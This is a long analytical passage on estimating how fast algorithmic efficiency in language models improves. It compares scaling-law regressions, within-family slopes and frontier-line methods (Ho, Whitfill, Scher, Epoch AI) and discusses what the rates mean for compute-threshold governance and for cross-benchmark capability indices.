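Two years later both of them joined Ho and colleagues in doing the same for language models. The group collected over 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. About 231 had all the data the analysis needed: a date, a parameter count, the size of the training text, and a perplexity score on one of three standard test texts, two drawn from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Loss also depends on how a model's tokenizer splits the text, so some of these comparisons are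 imprecise. The group excluded distilled models and models that look up text while answering, since these probably scale differently.

Their starting point is a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, usually called the Chinchilla law after a model trained with its help:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. Ho and colleagues then assume that each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying N and D:

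effective N = N × e^(a × t)  and  effective D = D × e^(b × t)

where t is the number of years since some reference date. If b is 0.7, for example, a developer gets as much out of a given text as a developer a year earlier would have got from twice as much. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives the equation they fit:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α × a × t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β × b × t)

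The regression estimates the exponents α and β and the two yearly coefficients, α × a and β × b. Dividing each yearly coefficient by its exponent gives a and b. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b, and

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / (a + b)

In the NeurIPS version of the paper, the exponent for parameters is 0.083 and its yearly coefficient is −0.001, so a is about −0.01. The exponent for data is 0.030 and its yearly coefficient is 0.038, so b is about 1.27. The sum of a and b is 1.25, which gives a halving time of 6.6 months. The published halving time is 6.1 months, which is a median over bootstrap samples.

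Because the exponents are so small, a slight error in one of them changes the estimated halving time considerably. The 90% interval for the data exponent runs from 0.020 to 0.050. Raising it from 0.03 to 0.04, with everything else fixed, lengthens the halving time from 6.6 to 8.9 months.

These figures don't reliably divide progress between better use of data and better use of parameters, even though they seem to attribute all of it to data. In the bootstrap samples, the two yearly coefficients move in opposite directions, so a higher estimate of progress from data comes with a lower one from parameters. Anson Ho later reported in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters, while the total stayed much more stable. The estimate of b also includes any improvement in the quality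 of training text, which the equation cannot separate from better methods.

### Choosing among the variants

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of the equation. Some have separate exponents for each test text, some allow progress only in parameters or only in data, and some let the exponents change over time. To compare them, they fitted each variant to all the models except one, predicted the loss of the omitted model, and repeated this for every model. The variant they prefer gives each test text its own A and B, but uses the same exponents and the same pace of progress for all three. Its predictions account for about 91% of the variation in the losses. Another variant predicted slightly better, but it has two more coefficients and produces a separate rate of progress for each test text.

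The variants with changing exponents did nearly as well, at 88% to 91%. If the exponents change, the saving depends on scale, so the published losses aren't enough to determine whether a single yearly rate is the right description.

The preferred variant also leaves out E, which the data were too noisy to pin down. Ho and colleagues checked this choice and several others:

| Change to the preferred variant | Median halving time | Interval |
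|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 months | 3.3–11.3 (90%) |
| Include the irreducible loss E | 5.4 months | 2.4–10.8 (90%) |
| Allow for vocabulary size | 5.5 months | 2.6–11.8 (90%) |
| Model the similarity of results from the same paper | 4.5 months | 1.5–9.9 (90%) |
| Count repeated text in full | 3.0 months | 0.9–22.0 (95%) |
| Count repeated text with diminishing returns | 3.4 months | 0.9–10.9 (95%) |

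The estimate depends most on how repeated text is treated. For about 100 of the models, the number of passes through the training data is unknown. If we assume one pass for those models and count repeats in full elsewhere, the median halving time drops to 1.7 months, with an interval from −7.3 to 20.2 months. A negative halving time means that the compute requirement rose, so this version is consistent with no progress. Ho and colleagues distrust it because a few papers report 100 to 1,000 passes, and the later passes teach a model very little.

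### Why the interval widened

Both versions of the paper give a headline halving time of about 8 months. The preprint of March 2024 puts a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months around it, while the conference version has a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. It looks as if the evidence got much weaker within a year, but most of the difference comes from a change in what the interval describes. The preprint's range is for the preferred variant alone. The later one pools many variants, so it also includes the doubt about which equation is right. The preprint had a pooled interval as well, but not in its summary. At the same 95% level the figures compare like this:

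| | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred variant: median | 8.4 months | 6.1 months |
| Preferred variant: 95% interval | 4.5–14.3 | 2.4–14.8 |
| Pooled variants: median | 7.8 months | 7.5 months |
| Pooled variants: 95% interval | 1.5–17.6 | 0.9–24.6 |

Between the preprint and the conference version, Ho and colleagues rechecked the data, corrected errors, and changed how they pooled the fits. The preprint combined the ten best-scoring fits, which could include the same equation several times with different settings. The conference version combines the best fit of each type of equation, so the types that predict less well now count too.

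In yearly terms, the wider interval runs from about 1.5× to 64×. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end. They also estimated the trend directly from models that scored about as well as either Megatron-LM or ALiBi. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 11.7 months, and the compute needed to match ALiBi halved every 16.6 months. Both rates are slower than the headline figure, though each is based on a handful of models.

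### Scale, algorithms and the Transformer

At one halving every 7.5 months, the nine years from 2014 to 2023 contain 14.4 halvings, a gain of about 22,000×. Ho and colleagues estimate that the physical compute developers used grew about a million-fold over the same period. Multiplying the two gains gives a 22 billion-fold growth in effective compute, about 58% of which came from physical compute on a logarithmic scale.

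The 22,000× figure is an extrapolation. No comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000×, and Gundlach and colleagues, based on their experiments, attribute much of the total to methods whose advantage grows with compute. Ho and colleagues warn against concluding that today's methods would let a tiny model match a huge one.

Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, as Erdil and Besiroglu had done, and attributed 60–95% of the improvement in perplexity to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms. In the conference version's figures, algorithms account for 24% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network (an older design that reads text one token at a time) and GPT-3, but only 5% between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-2, released a year later. The share fell because spending on compute grew faster, which doesn't imply that innovation slowed. Ho and colleagues tested for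 a change in the pace of innovation in each year from 2016 to 2020 and found no strong evidence of one.

Scaling appears to matter more for language models than for image recognition, but part of the difference comes from how scaling is defined. For language models, it includes using more training text as well as more compute. When compute and data are combined in the same way for image classifiers, scaling accounts for between 29% and 75% of the progress, which overlaps with the range for language models.

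To estimate the Transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues added a factor to the equation that lowers the loss of every Transformer by the same percentage. Their data include 103 Transformers and 127 other models, and the best-fitting reduction is 5.4%. Because loss falls so slowly with compute in this fit, an older design would need 9.6 times as much compute to make up the difference at 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval of 4.3× to 34.5×. (The preprint gave 7.2×, with a 95% interval of 3.3× to 45.7×.) The 9.6× gain equals nearly two years of progress at the average pace, but it is far below the 61× that Hernandez and Brown got from a single pair of translation models.

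### When compute and time rise together

A regression can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of the date if the two rise together. In language modelling they largely did, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the contributions hard to tell apart.

Suppose the only three models in existence are these (all invented): one from 2019 with 10²⁰ FLOP that scores 40, one from 2020 with 10²¹ FLOP that scores 50, and one from 2021 with 10²² FLOP that scores 60. Each year brings ten times the compute and 10 more points. Many explanations fit perfectly, including these:

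| Points per tenfold increase in compute | Points per year from better methods | Implied efficiency progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | none |
| 8 | 2 | 1.8× per year |
| 5 | 5 | 10× per year |

The last column follows from the ratio r/k. In the bottom row, for example, a year of better methods adds as many points as a tenfold increase in compute. More models on the same path would not help distinguish between the three rows, since all three would fit them equally well.

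A model off the path would help, such as a small one from 2021 trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, for which the three rows give predicted scores of 40, 44 and 50. Real data include such models because university researchers kept publishing small ones while companies built increasingly large ones. These small, late models provide most of the information needed to separate the effect of compute from that of time.

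They can do it properly only if their methods are as good as everyone else's that year. Suppose the bottom row is correct and progress is 10× per year, but the small model comes from a group with weaker methods and scores 44 instead of 50. All four models now fit the middle row exactly, and the analyst reports 1.8× per year. If instead the small group has unusually good methods, perhaps because it has little compute to waste, and its model scores 54, the best fit is 3 points per tenfold increase in compute and 7 points per year. That implies progress of more than 200× per year.

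### Whitfill's objection

Whitfill (2025) makes this argument formally in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Ho and colleagues' equation treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods, which is plainly untrue. Developers also choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small trials. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the regression attributes part of their advantage to the data, so the estimated exponent is too high and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If developers with better methods use less data, both errors are reversed.

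Developers with more data could plausibly have better or worse methods. A well-funded company may have both the largest datasets and the best engineers, in which case the published rate of progress is too low. But a company that can already lead the market with a modest training run has little reason to pay for a bigger one, which would make the published rate too high. To gauge the possible size of the bias, Whitfill took the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' collection and simulated losses with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how widely the simulated developers differ in quality, which Whitfill had to assume.

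He also gives a rough indication of the error's direction. Controlled experiments that keep the method fixed give a data exponent of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the preprint by Ho and colleagues. The exponent is the denominator of the ratio, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 lowers the estimated rate of progress by a factor of about nine. The headline halving time would rise from 8 months to six years, equivalent to progress of about 1.12× per year. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

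A ninefold correction is probably too large, though. Whitfill calls his a first-pass argument, and the two exponents measure slightly different things. The experimental exponent applies to the loss above the floor E, while the preferred variant of Ho and colleagues has no floor. The loss above a floor shrinks faster, in percentage terms, than the whole loss, so the same curve gives a larger exponent when the formula includes a floor. Including E hardly changed Ho and colleagues' exponents, but this was a weak test because their fit put the floor near zero. Ho and colleagues think the range of their data explains more of the gap. About 80% of their models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and over most of that range scaling laws with large and small exponents have similar slopes.

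Whitfill also found a bug in the paper's code, though according to Epoch AI it didn't change the numbers much. The selection problem is more serious because collecting more published results would not fix it. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or using an outside event that changed developers' compute without changing the quality of their methods.

### A slope measured within model families

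Another way around the problem is to measure the effect of compute separately, on models that share a recipe. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this with METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent completes successfully half the time. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each developer used nearly the same methods throughout its family, so differences in quality between developers can't distort the slope. They then subtracted the growth in compute from the growth in performance:

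efficiency growth = (growth of time horizon / slope) − growth of compute

Each growth rate is the yearly change in a natural logarithm. This rough calculation uses published trends. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows at 1.19 a year. The slope is 0.454, so doubling the compute lengthens the horizon by 37%. Dividing 1.19 by 0.454 gives 2.62, the growth in effective compute. If actual compute grew fourfold a year, which is 1.39 on this scale, subtracting it leaves 1.23, or 3.4× per year. Whitfill and colleagues get 1.265 from their own sample, or about 3.5× per year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2× to 37×. Epoch AI lists their estimate in round numbers as 3×, with a range of 2× to 40×.

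This result is close to that of Ho and colleagues, though it comes from different models and a different measure of performance. Unlike theirs, it also includes some gains from post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. Estimates from exam-style benchmarks tend to be higher.

The calculation is still very sensitive to the slope. With the same round numbers, a slope of 0.6 would give 1.8× per year and a slope of 0.35 would give 7.4×. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the slope from 30 data points. Most of the time horizons behind those points were converted from scores on other tests rather than measured directly, and METR tested the Llama models directly but less carefully than usual.

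Applying the slope to other models also assumes that a better recipe shifts the line without changing its slope. A single slope fits both families well. It accounts for 95% of the variation within them once Whitfill and colleagues adjust for models trained on more or less text than was ideal for their size. But both families consist of Transformers from 2024, so the fit provides little evidence about the recurrent networks that make up much of Ho and colleagues' data.

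## Drawing the frontier from released models

Released models also allow a more direct method that needs no scaling law. We can fit a line through the models that each reached a target score with less compute than any earlier model, as we did with the invented models A, C and D. Aaron Scher applied this method to about 80 real language models in a study published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in December 2025. His two main estimates, 16× and 60× per year, are far above the roughly 3× per year that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 from published test losses.

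### One line for each score

Scher took his compute figures from Epoch AI's database, corrected a few that looked wrong, and kept only those graded "confident" or "likely". For performance he used the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models. The index was then a plain average of ten benchmarks. He set a target every five points on the index and drew a line for each. A model counts towards every target it reaches, so one that scores 42 can appear on the lines for 5, 10 and so on up to 40.

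| Target score | First and last model on the line | Models on the line | Fall in compute per year | Weight in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 7 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 3 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 6 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 8 | 8.6× | 9 |
| 25 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 7 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 5 | 17× | 8 |
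| 35 | January 2025 – September 2025 | 5 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | January 2025 – September 2025 | 6 | 16× | 8 |
| 45 | February 2025 – September 2025 | 6 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | August 2025 – September 2025 | 2 | 2.1× | 0 |
| 55 | August 2025 – September 2025 | 2 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | August 2025 – September 2025 | 2 | 5.7× | 0 |

The median of the twelve rates is 16× per year. The 60× figure is a weighted mean, with weights Scher chose by judgement. He averaged the slopes of the lines, measured in powers of ten, and got 1.76, which is 57× per year. Averaging the yearly factors with the same weights would give about 3,600×, nearly all of it from the target of 45. Even on the logarithmic scale, removing that target lowers the weighted mean to 25×, while the median stays at 16×.

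The twelve rates are not independent, because GPT-4 starts the first four lines and the lines for 30 to 50 all end on the same day, 10 September 2025. The lines for the highest targets also cover very little time. The two models on the line for 60 came out 55 days apart, and their compute differs by a factor of only 1.3. If one of those compute estimates were wrong by a factor of 3, the yearly rate would change by a factor of about 1,500, which is a good reason to give such lines no weight.

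Scher tried other selections of models. With only the "confident" compute estimates, the median is 13× and the weighted mean 47×. With all models that have a compute estimate of any grade, the weighted mean is 55× but the median rises to 70×, mainly because the four highest lines then start with Grok 4, an xAI model that used a very large amount of compute. The line for 50 then implies a yearly fall by a factor of 2.7 × 10¹⁶. The median is therefore more robust than the mean, but it still changes with the selection of models. After also considering earlier studies, Scher expected 20× for the coming year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

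### The same method on another scale

Ho and colleagues had already used a very similar method in an appendix to the *Rosetta Stone* paper. They used their own merged scale instead of the Intelligence Index. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They divided the scale into overlapping bands 0.3 wide. In each band, they started with the first model that had a compute estimate, kept each later model that used less compute than all the models before it, and fitted a line if at least three models remained.

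Ten bands passed this test, and their rates run from 2× to 400× per year, with a median of about 10×. Rates can differ widely between neighbouring bands. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gives 300×, while the band from 1.4 to 1.7 gives 10×. This gap comes from which handful of models falls inside each band, not from a difference in AI progress.

Unlike Scher's targets, the bands have an upper edge. A new low-compute model that far exceeds the target would lower one of his lines but fall outside the band. This may partly explain why the bands give a lower median, though with so few models it is hard to be sure.

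Ho and colleagues also held training compute roughly fixed and tracked how capability changed over time. They grouped models whose training compute was within a factor of about 1.4 of a reference amount. Across 19 reference amounts, the best capability rose by between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. At the median rate, going from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's would take roughly two and a half years with no increase in training compute.

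They consider these direct estimates less reliable than their main method, which gives 6× per year. Scher disagreed, pointing out that the main method takes its crucial slope from only 12 Llama models, so it hardly uses more data. That is a fair reply to a complaint about sample size, but a reader who commented on Scher's study saw a different problem with fitting lines directly. The results span a wide range and depend on choices that ought not to matter.

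### Noisy estimates and missing models

Some of this sensitivity comes from picking the lowest compute figure each time. Suppose ten models reach a target over a year, all using the same amount of compute, so there was no progress. Epoch AI's "likely" estimates have a 90% margin of a factor of 10. If the errors are random and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the lowest of the ten estimates will on average be too low by a factor of almost nine, and the staircase would show the compute requirement falling by that much. With "confident" estimates, which have a margin of a factor of 3, it would still fall almost threefold.

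The errors can't cancel out, because an estimate that is far too high usually has no effect beyond keeping a model off the line. A line also can never slope upwards. Scher's early versions gave a trend of about 200× per year because the database had mistaken compute figures for a couple of models, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. He checked and corrected the figures for the models that moved the trend most, but ordinary noise is harder to spot than a clear mistake.

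Progress can look too fast if the compute estimate for the first model on a line is too high, or if that model really did waste compute. Grok 3 starts the line for a target of 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same target with far less compute according to the database. It is implausible that training methods improved by an order of magnitude that week. Ho and colleagues give a similar example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million, over a year.

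Small differences in score can also determine which models are included. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 49.9, which Artificial Analysis displayed as 50, but Scher used the unrounded scores, so the model missed the target of 50. If it had scored a tenth of a point higher, the line for that target could have started months earlier.

To test how much each model matters, Scher removed the models on each line one at a time and redrew the line. At a target of 20, with eight models, the result is fairly stable, ranging from 8× to 33× per year. At a target of 10, with three models, it ranges from 1.15× to 10 million× per year. Most of the slopes stayed high, and he concluded that outliers are not the main reason for the fast rates. This seems right about the direction of the result, but the test gives little reason to trust the exact number.

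Removing known models one by one can't reveal the effect of missing models. Many closed models have no usable compute estimate. OpenAI's o1, for example, would have reached a score of 45 before Grok 3, and plausibly with less compute. If so, Grok 3 doesn't belong on the line, and the true slope is shallower. Models are also missing at the bottom of the scale. GPT-4 is the first model on the line for a score of 5, even though it scored 21.5, because weaker models trained with less compute before 2023 lack either a score or a compute estimate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 8.3 but has no compute estimate.

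A gap later in the period has the opposite effect. If a developer quietly trained a model that reached 45 with very little compute in the summer of 2025, the compute actually required fell further than the line shows. Nobody knows which kind of gap matters more. Scher's critic in the comments expected missing models to make the estimates too low on balance.

Artificial Analysis had marked some scores, mostly for older models, as provisional estimates without explaining how it obtained them. Scher repeated the analysis with data from July 2024 onwards, when the company had run most of the tests itself, and the median and weighted mean hardly changed, at 17× and 71×. The compute figures generally cover only the main training run, but Scher believes later training added less than 10% for most of the models, with Grok 4 a clear exception.

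### The argument over Grok 3 and Llama 3.1

The same critic first argued that two wasteful models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B (the largest in Meta's Llama 3.1 family), drove the whole result. The critic thought that huge amounts of compute had been used to compensate for mediocre methods in both models, and that without them Scher would get rates much like those in earlier studies. The critic suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with models like these and with the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, since an average would be accurate for neither group.

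Llama 3.1 405B starts only the line for 25, and it isn't the most influential model even there. Neither model is on the lines for 30, 35 and 40, which still give 17×, 26× and 16×. When Scher reran the whole analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×.

The critic accepted that the claim was wrong but still thought the change was significant, given that it probably came from a single model, Grok 3. Removing Grok 3 does lower the slope at the target of 45 from 4.48 to 3.52 powers of ten per year, and that alone brings the weighted mean down to 44×. But the slope at 45 still implies a rate of over 3,000× per year, so Grok 3 isn't the only problem with that line.

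By the end they disagreed less than it first seemed. Scher said he wasn't confident in any particular number, only that the rate was more like 10× or 30× than 3×. The critic agreed that 3× is too low for this kind of progress, but still thought the method overestimates it, partly because newer models are more closely tuned to the benchmarks and spend more compute on each answer.

### Catching up and moving ahead

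"This kind" means catch-up progress, which starts only once some model has reached a capability. Scher's lines and the bands of Ho and colleagues measure only catch-up progress.

To measure how much new methods improve the most capable models, we would want to know how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model. Usually nobody has used the old methods to train a model that capable. If someone had, that model would have reached the capability first, and the newer one would count as catching up. Researchers therefore train smaller models with the old methods and extrapolate, so they face all the difficulties of scaling laws again.

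Catching up should be faster than going first. Developers who follow can train on the stronger model's outputs, and they may learn how its makers built it. Even without those details, they know the goal is achievable, which makes the effort easier to justify.

Scher points out, however, that if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the limit of capability, matching a better method with compute alone could take an enormous amount, and the method would count as a very large efficiency gain. He doesn't think the evidence settles how sharply returns diminish on practical tasks. So a catch-up rate of 16× per year doesn't imply that the best models would improve as if developers had 16 times more compute every year.

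### Two pairs as a check

A comparison of just two models avoids the fitted lines, though not the problem of choosing the models. Scher compared two from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which appeared about seven and a half months later. The first has 72 billion parameters and read 18 trillion tokens. With 10% added for later training, its compute is

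1.1 × 6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Scher estimates its training compute at 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, 11 times less than the older model's, and it beats that model on the benchmarks. An 11-fold saving in seven and a half months is a rate of about 47× per year. The same saving would take 7.1 months at 57× per year and more than ten months at 16×.

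The pair therefore fits the faster of his two headline rates, but it isn't independent evidence for that rate. Scher picked these models partly because both were near the frontier of compute efficiency when they came out, and a pair chosen that way will tend to show rapid progress. Unlike the older model, the newer one also writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. But the base versions of the two models, before any training in following instructions or reasoning, scored very similarly on a separate set of benchmarks, so most of the 11-fold saving seems not to come from the reasoning.

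The second pair covers a much longer period. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Both used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Epoch AI estimates how much compute an OpenAI model without reasoning training would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b, based on the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among such models. The result is an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× per year.

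Over a little more than five years, these rates compound to between about 40-fold and 4,000-fold, so the estimate is loose. Even the highest rate is still well below 47×. Progress may have sped up, or it may look slower when measured over five years on one exam than over seven months on two hand-picked models, and two pairs are too few to determine which.

### Forecasts for September 2026

Scher and his critic each forecast the least training compute of any model to score 65 on the Intelligence Index by 29 September 2026. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, which scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher offered to bet on his forecast, but his critic thought settling a bet would take too much time and offered only a competing forecast.

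| | Central forecast (FLOP) | Implied fall in one year | 80% interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 20× | 1.9 × 10²² – 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Critic | 3 × 10²³ | 13× | 6 × 10²² – 1 × 10²⁴ |

The date has passed, but the forecasts can't be scored as written, because a score of 65 no longer means the same thing. The scale first changed with version 4.0 of the index, when the highest score fell from 73 to 50, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three of the tests, dropped another and changed the weights, which left the top model at 60. A smaller update in August changed the models that grade the answers, and Artificial Analysis (2026) then ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 63.

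An announcement of version 4.3, reposted by the newsletter The Code, lists the same Claude Opus 5 at 51 and the two leading models at 53. Artificial Analysis's current version, 5.0.1, has nine tests, only four of which have a counterpart in the June version. Taken literally, the forecasts require a score that no model reached in any of the four revisions from 4.0 to 4.3.

Someone could still settle the matter by running the ten original tests on the most efficient new models. Another option is to use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated version of Ho and colleagues' merged scale. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives the model a score of 144 on that index, which ranked 10th of 142 tracked models at its release and ranks 100th of 242 now. That leaves many candidates to check, but the score they have to match is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives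 a range of about 142 to 148 around the score, and several models from 2025 are within one point of it.

The other half of the question is training compute, which can't be determined from a model's size alone. In August 2026 Willison (2026) marvelled at Qwen 3.8 27B, which scored 52 on the index of the time, one point behind models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Despite its size, this model may have taken a lot of compute to train. If it uses all 27 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, as Qwen2.5 was, its training took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is only slightly less than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used and about ten times the critic's central forecast. The true number of tokens could be higher or lower.

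Even a perfect answer would do little to decide between the two forecasters, because their central figures differ by a factor of 1.6, less than the margin of error on a "confident" compute estimate, and the critic's interval lies entirely inside Scher's. A result near 3 × 10²⁴ would count against both forecasts.

### Ho's survey of the estimates

In February 2026 Anson Ho, lead author of two of the studies involved, collected the published rates in his essay for Epoch AI. These are the ones that mostly concern the main training run:

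| Study | Central estimate per year | Range | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5–64× | Scaling law fitted to published losses |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3× | 2–40× | Slope within model families |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | 6× | 2–50× | Slope within model families |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), regression | 20× | 7–40× | Capability fitted to compute and date |
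| Ho and colleagues (2025), bands | 10× | 2–400× | Lines through released models |
| MIRI | 16× | 2–200× (around Scher's own guess of 20×) | Lines through released models |

Ho calls the direct method "lines on a graph" and has mixed feelings about it. He thinks it is reasonable to discard the absurd rates and look at the median, but he trusts the method somewhat less because it produces such rates at all. He doesn't trust the more elaborate statistical models much either. He still believes that compute requirements fall severalfold each year, because different approaches all point to fast progress, as do individual cases such as GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b.

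The agreement among the six rows is weaker evidence than it appears, because some of them share data. Three rows come from one paper and use the same capability scores. That paper and Scher both use compute figures from Epoch AI, so an error in how Epoch AI estimates compute could affect four rows at once.

Ho's best guess is 10× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he says the guess might change from day to day. It is meant to cover all training, including the later stages, for which there is hardly any public data on compute. One of his checks makes 10× look high. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, which seems crazy to Ho because the two models' designs are not that different.

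### What the rates mean for compute thresholds

Some proposals for governing AI would forbid training runs above a compute limit or require approval for them. As efficiency improves, runs under the limit can produce more capable models. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers an international ban on training runs above a threshold, based on an agreement proposed by Scher and others. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, cites a range of 3× to 60× per year for efficiency progress and concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold.

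How often they would have to do so depends heavily on the rate of progress. At 3× per year, a threshold has to fall tenfold about every two years to keep the same capability out of reach. At 10× it has to fall that much every year, and at 60× every seven months. Below some point, the limit would apply to clusters of chips too small for anyone to monitor. In the extreme case Barnett describes, a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model, and limits on compute would be useless. He therefore argues that a pause lasting more than a few months would probably also need restrictions on research into better methods, and he considers the effects of continued progress almost impossible to reverse.

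The upper end of Barnett's range, 60×, deserves some caution. It is the weighted mean that drops to 25× without a single target score, and Scher's own expectation was 20×. It is also a rate of catching up, which is the right measure if a dangerous model already exists and the worry is how soon others can reproduce it with less compute. But Barnett's plan is mainly meant to stop anyone from training such a model in the first place. Nobody could then learn from the finished model or train on its outputs, so the threshold would probably erode more slowly than catch-up rates suggest.

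Thresholds also miss improvements that need little training compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including more computation while it answers. Barnett lists this extra computation as a separate threat to thresholds, since a model trained below the limit might become dangerous if users run it for long enough.

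## Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Nobody could score the two forecasts for September 2026 because the index behind them had changed. Changing benchmarks also make it hard to track efficiency over several years. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which means the best models all score close to full marks and the test no longer separates them. Researchers then switch to a harder test, but the older models all score near zero on it. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much stronger. As a result, models released a few years apart rarely have scores on the same tests.

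The 2025 *Rosetta Stone* paper avoids this problem by estimating each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of models tested on several benchmarks.

### Linking tests through shared models

Ho and colleagues give every model m a capability C_m and every test j a difficulty D_j, and measure both on the same scale. The expected score depends on the gap between them:

score of model m on test j = σ(α_j × (C_m − D_j))

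Here σ is the same S-shaped function that Erdil and Besiroglu used for image classifiers. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula closely resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams, but it uses overall benchmark scores instead of answers to single questions.

The slope α_j describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult tests, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21, on a version of the scale where GPT-5 is at 150. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A test with a steeper slope is better for distinguishing models of nearly equal capability, but it saturates sooner.

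Overlapping results can put models and tests on one scale, as an invented example shows. Suppose every slope is 1 and an easy test has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 73% on it, so its capability is 1, because σ(1) = 0.73. The old model scores 27% on a second test, so that test's difficulty is 2. A newer model never took the easy test, but it scores 50% on the second one, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, 2. It scores 27% on a third test, whose difficulty must then be 3. The formula predicts that the old model would score 12% on the third test, which it never took.

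The example had to start by assigning a difficulty to the easy test because we can infer only the gaps between capabilities and difficulties from scores. The predictions stay the same if we add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Using another test as the anchor makes little difference to their results.

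Their data consist of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete grid. They kept only models with results on at least four benchmarks, and fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so if capability later turns out to rise with compute, that relationship wasn't built into the method.

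### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which continues this scale, combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models appear on the index, funded the original paper, and some of its researchers co-wrote it. But Epoch AI has full rights over the index.

The formula has not changed, but Epoch AI now fits it with Bayesian methods, which give each model a range of plausible capabilities. It also rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the paper's scale those two models scored 1.81 and 2.65, so one old unit equals about 24 points. At that rate, GPT-4's old score of 1.60 becomes 125 and Claude 2's 1.40 becomes 120. In the Epoch AI data of 1 September 2026, which cover roughly 230 models, they score 126 and just under 120. The scale has therefore stayed fairly stable, despite many new models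 and a different fitting method.

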